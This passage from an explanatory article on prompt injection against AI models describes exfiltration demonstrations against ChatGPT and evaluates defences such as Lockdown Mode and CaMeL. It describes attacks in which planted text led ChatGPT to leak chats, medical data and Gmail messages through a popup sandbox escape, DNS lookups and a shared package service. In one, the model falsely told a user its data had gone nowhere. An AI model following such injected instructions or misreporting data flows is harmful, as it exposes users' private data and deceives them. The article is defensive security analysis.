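|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | Little, since files and stored pages can still contain it |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | Nothing directly |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which data and services it can reach | Leaves fewer services to find |
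| Persistence | The text stays in memory or stored data and acts again later | Nothing in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from the attacker | Cuts off live web pages as a source |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other people or systems | Limits agents and connected apps |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or does other harm | Closes many routes for stolen data |

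In ordinary computing, "privilege escalation" means gaining access rights, but in the kill chain model it means overcoming a language model's refusal to use abilities it already has. Attackers can often skip this stage. According to the longer paper behind the article, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), initial access may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. For example, looking up a file and including it in a reply is a normal task for an office assistant.

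Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents involving products in use. They report at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Either figure supports the claim that many attacks have several steps a defender could interrupt. Schneier and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed the user's video. A rule preventing the assistant from opening Zoom without the user's approval could have stopped this even after the model had accepted the instructions.

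### Barriers at different stages

Several filters that screen the same incoming text tend to miss the same attacks, but a barrier at a later stage requires the attacker to solve a different problem. To steal data from someone using Lockdown Mode, an attacker must write text that misleads the model and also find a way to send the data out that OpenAI has left open, because better wording can't open a closed network connection.

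The second term in the formula for passing two filters becomes the chance that data gets out once the model is misled. That chance is 0 if correct code covers every way out, but 1 if the attacker knows of an overlooked route that works every time.

Suppose a hostile text misleads the model in 20 per cent of attempts. If one reliable route is open, 1,000 attempts produce about 200 thefts. Once OpenAI closes that route, and if no others are open, they produce none. An average failure rate would describe this control badly, because its safety depends on whether an open route exists, who knows about it and how long it stays open.

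### A popup outside the sandbox

In November 2026 the security company Check Point published a way around Lockdown Mode that used HTML previews rather than web browsing or images. This feature, which ChatGPT had gained in February, displays web page code written in a chat as a working page. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that previews were not on OpenAI's list of restricted features.

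Web pages can contain programs, so OpenAI isolated the preview in a sandbox made of two nested frames. The page could not read ChatGPT's cookies or stored data, and if it tried to load outside material, the user was asked for approval. ChatGPT also replaced the page's command for opening popup windows with one that asked the user first.

However, the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups and let them run outside the sandbox. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) explains that a page could create another frame inside itself with an unaltered copy of the command. A window opened from that frame escaped both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode.

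In the desktop app that Check Point calls ChatGPT Classic, the attack did not require a click. The researchers built a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and share. The malicious GPT sent the chat history to their server while the victim talked to it. In a web browser, the victim had to click inside the preview first, because browsers normally block popups that the user did not ask for.

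An attacker could also use the popup to deceive people. In the desktop app, it kept ChatGPT's icon and the attacker controlled its title and contents, so the researchers could show a convincing offer of a "ChatGPT update" that was really malicious software. They could also sign the victim out and show a fake login page. These attacks still required the victim to click a link or type a password.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the two popup permissions from the outer frame. Check Point tried the technique again, found that it no longer worked, and published its report on 5 November.

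A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same preview. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), an attacker could share a conversation containing a malicious page. If the recipient clicked the preview once, the attacker's code ran with access to the recipient's logged-in session and could take over the account. The attack did not require the recipient's assistant to follow any instruction, so it was an ordinary software flaw. Brodt and colleagues likewise do not count software exploits as promptware if no prompt triggers them.

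### Data hidden in name lookups

Earlier in the year, Check Point had found two other ways to get data out of ChatGPT. The first started in the container, an isolated environment where ChatGPT runs Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI had blocked the container from making ordinary internet connections, but programs inside it could still use the domain name system (DNS), which finds the numerical address behind a website's name.

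When a program looks up a domain name, the request can travel through several servers until it reaches one that the name's owner controls. If the program puts private text into the name, the owner receives that text. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send out summaries of a conversation this way. An attacker might advertise such a prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features, and wait for people to paste it into their chats.

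The researchers also built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT gave an assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not.

According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if the container could not send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. Users therefore can't rely on an assistant's statements about where data has gone. The researchers also used the same channel in the other direction, to send commands into the container and run them there. The results went straight to their server, bypassing the checks on ChatGPT's replies.

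OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February, a week after it announced Lockdown Mode. The researchers demonstrated the theft in ordinary conversations. Lockdown Mode still allows analysis of uploaded files, so its published restrictions alone might not have prevented the theft.

### A clipboard shared between accounts

Check Point Research reported the other channel on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT gives different accounts separate containers, which cannot contact each other directly. But the containers could all reach an internal service that supplies software packages, and they could attach notes to the items stored there. One account's container could then read a note written by another account's container. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers' description of the service as a "shared clipboard".

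In the demonstration, the victim's ChatGPT followed a planted instruction to look there for commands. The instruction could arrive in a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out the hidden command to fetch data from the victim's connected Gmail account. It left the result in the package service, where the attacker's ChatGPT account could collect it.

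The attacker needed neither the victim's password nor a server to receive the data. Even if OpenAI had blocked every connection to the outside world, the attacker could still have collected the emails by logging in to ChatGPT. Keeping data inside OpenAI's network does not protect one customer from another when both use that network.

On a personal account, Lockdown Mode would probably have protected the Gmail messages by blocking live access to the app, but an attacker could still have taken the conversation and any uploaded files. The channel had already stopped working when Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved.

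### What the text did and what the code allowed

All three thefts combined an attacker's instructions with a fault in the software around the model:

| | Name lookups | Package service | HTML preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the attacker's text | Made ChatGPT put private data into lookups | Made ChatGPT collect and obey hidden commands | Made ChatGPT pass chat messages to a malicious page |
| Fault in the software | The isolated container could still send lookups | Containers of different accounts could read the same notes | Popups could leave the sandbox |
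| Data taken in the demonstration | A patient's name and medical assessment | Data from a Gmail account | Chat messages |
| Where it went | The researchers' server | Another ChatGPT account | The researchers' server |
| Repair | Fix deployed by 20 February 2026 | Service shut down | Popup permissions removed by 18 September 2026 |

Each theft needed both a model that followed the attacker's instructions and code that did something its programmers did not intend. Without the software faults, the instructions might still have produced an odd or dishonest answer, but the data would not have left by these routes. The faults would have existed without the instructions, but nothing would have led ChatGPT to use them.

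ChatGPT is supposed to follow the instructions of the person who configured a custom GPT, so a model that always knew who was speaking might still obey a dishonest author. Such an author abuses the user's trust. OpenAI officially gives authors no access to other people's conversations with their GPTs, but the name lookups and the popup both let a dishonest author get around that access control.

The published accounts describe only demonstrations. Duggan found no sign that anyone had used the popup against real users, but noted that nobody had established whether anyone did so before the fix. Victims would have had little to report, because the theft could happen without a warning or a click.

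### Flaws that someone can patch

Once OpenAI removed the popup permissions, an attacker could no longer reopen that route by rewording the prompt. The fix worked without making the model better at recognising attacks. There is no comparable setting to remove that would stop a model from following instructions in a stranger's text.

This makes a control like Lockdown Mode easier to repair, but it doesn't make it complete. A deterministic check behaves consistently in the cases it covers, but the developers may not have covered every case. The three routes started in different places: a page on the user's screen, a lookup service and a package store inside OpenAI.

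OpenAI describes the mode as a list of features to restrict, which adds to the difficulty because a new feature can stay available until somebody recognises it as a way for data to get out. A more cautious design would keep new features off in Lockdown Mode until engineers had checked them. Users of the mode would then have had to do without HTML previews at first, in addition to the other conveniences they give up.

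TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports Check Point's advice that organisations examine both the model and the applications, connectors and other software around it. Check Point sells security products, but its three findings are good evidence for the advice. Duggan suggests that companies relying on Lockdown Mode record it as a reduction in risk, not a guarantee, which matches OpenAI's description.

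### Who should give up the features

In February OpenAI said the mode was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and was "not necessary for most users". It first released the mode only on plans for businesses, schools and healthcare. In June it extended the mode to personal accounts, for people who need more security or who sometimes want stricter protection even if it means fewer features.

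Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, wrote that the loss of functionality was worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Willison concluded from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. They can both be right, since most people may reasonably accept that risk when few attackers would design an email to target them.

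But some of Check Point's lures, such as a prompt that promises free premium features or a custom GPT that offers medical advice, could catch anyone who tried them. The doctor demonstration involved an ordinary user with private test results. The sensitivity of a conversation is therefore a better guide to who needs the mode than the user's job. OpenAI comes closer to this on its current help page, where it recommends the mode for people and organisations that handle sensitive data.

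How much users lose in Lockdown Mode depends on the task. A lawyer who wants a summary of an uploaded contract loses little. A journalist following today's news may get old pages or none, and cannot use Deep Research instead. Brinsa considers the trade-off fair but argues that customers who accept a weaker product are entitled to have the restrictions apply everywhere their data can go.

Users can keep Lockdown Mode on and disable it for a single chat, which makes it more practical. However, the mode does not change ChatGPT's memory. If memory is on, ChatGPT could carry a private detail from a protected chat into an unprotected one, where live browsing and connected apps are available again. Someone who switches between the two would need to manage memory separately.

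## CaMeL, which enforces permissions outside the model

Lockdown Mode protects private data by switching off features that could leak it, whatever the user is doing. CaMeL leaves the assistant's tools on, but before each tool call, ordinary code checks whether the data in the call may go to its destination. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the design in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume that hostile text can mislead any model that reads it, so they use one model to choose the tools without seeing such text and a second model, which has no tools, to read it.

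### Two models and an interpreter

The split between the models comes from the "dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains what CaMeL adds: a program that sets out the task, and a record of where each piece of data came from. The system handles a request in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, containing the tool calls the task needs. It never receives the emails, files or web pages that those calls return.
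2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. Some lines require understanding a text, such as finding an address in an email. The interpreter passes that text to a reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the type the program asked for.
4. The interpreter labels every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two labels: Sources, which records where the value came from, and Readers, which lists who may read it. A value that the program derives from others inherits their labels.
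5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Hardy used "capability" for a reference that lets its holder open a file, but here it means a label that stays with a piece of data and helps determine where the data may go. CaMeL's policies also check the values in a tool call, whereas Uppala's tool-hiding proxy checked only which tool an assistant called.

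*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan control-flow integrity, a term from software security. The assistant's tool calls always follow a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain a branch, such as "if the meeting is tomorrow, send a reminder", and an attacker's text can affect whether that branch runs but can't add a new one.

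### A document for Bob

The CaMeL paper uses the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose a contractor can edit those notes and has replaced Bob's address with their own. The planning model, which receives only the request, writes something like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
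name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

By the last line, the interpreter holds four labelled values:

| Value | Content | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | The text of the notes | The notes file, which the contractor can edit | User, Bob, contractor |
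| name | "Budget" | The notes, through the reading model | User, Bob, contractor |
| address | The contractor's address | The notes, through the reading model | User, Bob, contractor |
| document | The budget | The company's files, under a name from the notes | User, Bob |

The user may open both files, so delegated permission allows everything up to this point. The interpreter now runs the policy for sending email. Suppose the policy allows an email only if the recipient may already read the attachment:

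recipient ∈ Readers(document).

The contractor is not in the set {user, Bob}, so the interpreter refuses the call and the budget stays inside the company.

The dual LLM pattern alone would have sent it. The contractor's text never reached the planning model, and the plan was what the user wanted, but one value in it was false. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's design, and he accepts that it was one.

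The contractor could instead leave the address alone and replace the document's name with that of the salary file, which only the user may read. A policy that checked only whether the recipient was trusted would allow the salaries to be sent to Bob. The policy on readers blocks this because Bob is not allowed to read the file.

### Asking the user

The same policy also blocks legitimate requests. Suppose nobody has tampered with the notes, and Bob asked for the budget because he had no access to it. Because Bob is not among the file's readers, the interpreter blocks an email that the user wants to send. The labels don't record whether the user means to share the file, so a developer may have the interpreter ask the user for approval.

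Approval is a weak control when people have to give it often, as Fisher and Galluzzo warned. The CaMeL paper lists the resulting user fatigue among the system's limitations, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) counts tired or overloaded approvers as a safety risk in themselves. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

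CaMeL's labels could at least make the confirmation question shown to the user more informative. An ordinary assistant might ask "Send the budget to Bob?" when the address is actually the contractor's. CaMeL's interpreter could add that the address came from the meeting notes and that its owner has no access to the budget. The contractor can't alter this information because code supplies it. The user still has to read it, and is more likely to do so if the policies are precise enough that such questions are rare.

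### What the guarantee leaves out

If the interpreter and its policies are correct, text that the assistant reads cannot add a tool call to the plan, and the interpreter blocks any call that a policy forbids. An attacker cannot change this by rewording the text. Even so, the paper answers "No" to its own question of whether prompt injection is now solved.

An attacker can still make the assistant give false information. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, planted text can make the reading model write a false one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry can change everything the email says, though not who receives it.

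The assistant's answer can also leak data. EchoLeak did this with an image address in the text that Copilot displayed. A policy on tool calls would not cover such an address unless the developer also treated loading an image as an action that needs permission.

CaMeL doesn't protect against the user's own message either, because the planning model trusts it. CoSnitch submitted a stranger's words to Copilot as if the user had typed them. CaMeL would have turned those words into a program, and only the policies on individual tool calls could have stopped that program.

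Information can leak without any forbidden value leaving. Suppose a plan loads a public web page once for each unread email. The page's owner can count the visits and learn how many emails there are. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a related gap in how CaMeL tracks data. Consider this program:

```
high = "no"
if salary > 50000:
    high = "yes"
```

If the salary is above 50,000, the interpreter can record that the new value of "high" depends on the salary. If the salary is lower, the last line never runs and "high" keeps its harmless label, although "no" now reveals that the salary is 50,000 or less. Designers of such systems often tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer, but a program that repeated the test with many amounts would reveal the salary itself. However, the attacker does not write the program and would need the user's request to produce one with this structure.

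CaMeL's protection of data depends on the policies people write for it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Text planted in that message replaced her ID with the attacker's. The assistant followed the right plan, reading the message and then granting access, but it gave access to the attacker. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they had set a policy for the door tool. A policy that accepted only IDs the owner had registered would have blocked the request.

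### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the simulated office that Nasr and colleagues used, has 97 ordinary tasks. The revised abstract of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended assistant. Other figures show a much larger drop. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, an older model, with their own runs of an undefended assistant. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which each present a competing defence, report new runs of CaMeL.

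| Figures from | Tasks solved without a defence | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| *Kairos*, policies on | 87.0% | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | not compared here | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

The security results are consistent, but the share of tasks solved ranges from 30 to 77 per cent. The tests used different models and versions of CaMeL, and the policies also affect how many tasks it solves. A figure for CaMeL's usefulness therefore means little without the model and policies used.

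Attacks also make an undefended assistant less useful, which narrows the gap between it and CaMeL in some tests. With GPT-4o, CaMeL solved 54.5 per cent of tasks under attack and the undefended assistant solved 50.0 per cent. *Kairos* reports that CaMeL did worse, with 37.0 per cent against 72.0 per cent without a defence.

CaMeL also costs more to run. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times the normal number of input tokens and 2.73 times the normal number of output tokens. A smaller model could do some of the reading, since finding an address is easier than writing a plan. Willison notes that this model could run on the user's own device, so the company supplying the planning model would never receive the user's files.

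Most of these attack figures come from fixed collections of attacks, which made the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke look stronger than they were. This is less of a concern for CaMeL's plan, which is complete before any hostile text arrives. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. They found that fixed tests often overstated a defence's strength, but some designs that restrict an agent's actions still gave protection.

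### Simpler designs, and the rule about privileges

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | The assistant can do only what is on the list |
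| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything | Hostile text can change what those calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can produce a false answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Hostile text can falsify a value the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | False values remain possible, within the limits of the policies |
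| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The message still influences the action that comes first |

Assistants with narrow jobs can use simple patterns. Suppose an assistant searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads the whole folder, instructions in a hostile file could make it send other files to a stranger. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The most a hostile file can then do is pass as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation. The chatbot might be limited to offering a link to the last order or directing the customer to the password settings, and no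 conversation could make it do anything else.

These patterns are ways of applying the privilege-drop rule that David C passed on, which came from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. If a model has read texts by several people, it should keep only the rights that all of them share with the user:

rights(model) = rights(user) ∩ rights(author 1) ∩ rights(author 2) ∩ …

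An assistant with only one model could not finish the task for Bob under this rule. Once it had read notes that the contractor might have written, it would have only the contractor's rights, and the contractor is not allowed to open the budget. CaMeL avoids this by applying the rule to each model separately. The reading model has no rights to any tool, so a stranger's text cannot mislead it into calling one. The planning model has read only the user's words and keeps the user's rights. The rule does not cover the values that pass from the reading model into the plan's tool calls, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies.

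The rule also requires the software to identify who wrote a text, and De Ceukelaire's forged emails show how easily it can get that wrong. A cautious developer can treat all text from outside the company as if a stranger wrote it.

### Rules around an ordinary agent

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an assistant around its interpreter. Much of the research in 2026 tried to get similar control over agents that work in the usual way, reading each result before they choose the next step. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, records every message, tool call and result in a graph. Arrows lead from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a logical language from database research. One rule blocks an action if

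the action sends data outside ∧ untrusted input influenced it ∧ sensitive data influenced it.

This rule lets code enforce a ban on Willison's lethal trifecta. An assistant may read a supplier's offer, open a confidential contract and write emails, but it may not send an email outside the company if both documents have influenced that email. The influence can be indirect, since FORGE traces it back through any number of steps.

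Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. In all three rows of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each set of tool results.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules about each action and the origin of its values | 62.5% | 0.9% |

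The stricter policy resembles the privilege-drop rule and prevented the assistant from doing most of its work. The more detailed policy almost doubled the number of completed tasks with about the same security. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks the harmful calls. Without those cases, the attack success rates were 0.3 per cent for the stricter policy and 0.2 per cent for the more detailed one. The remaining successful attacks involved the text of the final answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

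FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and its record of events is accurate. Code that opens its own network connection, for example, could bypass it. The guarantee also depends on the policy being correct. A model can translate a company's written rules into Datalog, but it may leave out a condition, so somebody has to check the translation.

Ji and colleagues propose a coarser system, SEAgent, based on mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what programs may do and the programs cannot change it. Developers label each tool in advance, for instance by whether it returns unverified outside text and how sensitive its actions are. SEAgent blocks any path from an unverified outside source to a moderately or highly sensitive action. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1 per cent of the time without protection and never with SEAgent.

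That result is weak evidence about usefulness, which Ji and colleagues measured on other sets of tasks. In one of these, API-Bank, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent looked something up on Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. This would prevent the false alarms, but because anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, it would also let strangers put instructions in text labelled as trusted.

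SEAgent can ask the user about an action instead of blocking it, and the user can answer "always allow this pattern". This creates a permanent exception, which reduces the number of questions but also applies when an attacker's text later follows the same path.

### Several agents, and policies that need checking

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL and no data policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the results summarised and included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sent messages. The first two agents' plans did not change, but the third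 agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email to its plan.

The text had lost its label when it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and passing the labels along with the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of it, and never with the fix. The failure was rare in that test, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can try to trigger it.

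Checking one call at a time also misses some rule violations. A security team might require that its assistant close every incident ticket it opens. The assistant would break that rule by omitting a call, so there would be no call to check. Nikolaou and colleagues instead examine CaMeL's whole program before it runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, their checker returns that path so the planning model can try to repair the plan. Checking early also saves work when a plan lacks a necessary approval, which CaMeL would otherwise detect only at the step that needs it.

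The policies themselves can be wrong. *Tether* (2026) describes writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone, and offers a way to prove that a policy has the effect its author intended. The author specifies a bad outcome, such as secret data reaching the agent. The proof must then establish that

for every sequence of actions a, the state after a is not bad.

A language model attempts the proof, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies it, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The proof covers sequences of any length, but it covers only the bad outcomes that the author thought to specify.

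*From Denial to Detour* argues that a refusal should cover the tool's effect as well as the tool itself, because an agent may otherwise reach the same result another way.

### How much usefulness is left

Critics object that such designs make agents much less useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point to CaMeL's custom interpreter, its need for separate policies in each field, and the tasks it fails to complete. They prefer a second model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results. With it, GPT-4o completed 74.1 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and no attack succeeded. But they warn that existing benchmarks contain weak attacks. The second model also has to read the hostile text, so an adaptive attacker can try to mislead it, and the result is not the kind of guarantee CaMeL gives for its plan.

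Some requests are hard to plan in advance. If a user writes "deal with whatever my manager's latest email asks for", the planning model can't list the necessary calls, because they depend on an email it isn't allowed to read. Ma and colleagues call such requests action-open and found that attacks succeeded much more often on them than on precise requests. CaMeL therefore loses the most usefulness on the requests where an ordinary agent is most vulnerable. The loss is still substantial, because people typically leave at least some details to the agent.

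Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They think it is more productive to ask which limited agents can do useful work safely. That answer suits a company that needs an invoice assistant or a shop chatbot, but not someone who wants one assistant to handle everything.

Other results suggest the loss can shrink. Palumbo and colleagues' detailed policy kept far more tasks possible than the strict one. In their simulated airline, FORGE even raised the share of customer-service tasks completed from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, because it explained each refusal, which let the agent correct its mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that more capable models lost less under their version of CaMeL. But they tested it without data policies, so stronger models may not reduce the number of approvals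 a user has to give.

*The LLMbda Calculus* supports controlled endorsement, in which the system deliberately treats a particular untrusted value as trusted. In Bob's case, code could check the address from the notes against the company directory and endorse it if it belongs to Bob. The plan could then continue without prompting the user, if the policy allows Bob to have the document. Each endorsement is an exception to the guarantee, so reviewers need to examine endorsements most closely.

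Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because what they click depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to these agents, with additional token use equal to 1.88 times the undefended agent's total. Attackers could still influence the agent with fake cookie banners or altered pixels. An extra check by two models raised the additional token use to 6.57 times that total, but the altered pixels still got past it, and it could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without obstructing ordinary tasks.

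There is little public evidence that commercial products use CaMeL itself. Like CaMeL, Google's policy engine for Workspace and Microsoft's Defender check in Copilot Studio intervene between the model and its tools. Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE on two systems already in use. In OpenClaw, it stopped private information from passing between agents through their shared memory. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat for programmers, it prevented the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. These were research trials, and neither OpenClaw's developers nor Microsoft had adopted FORGE as a feature.
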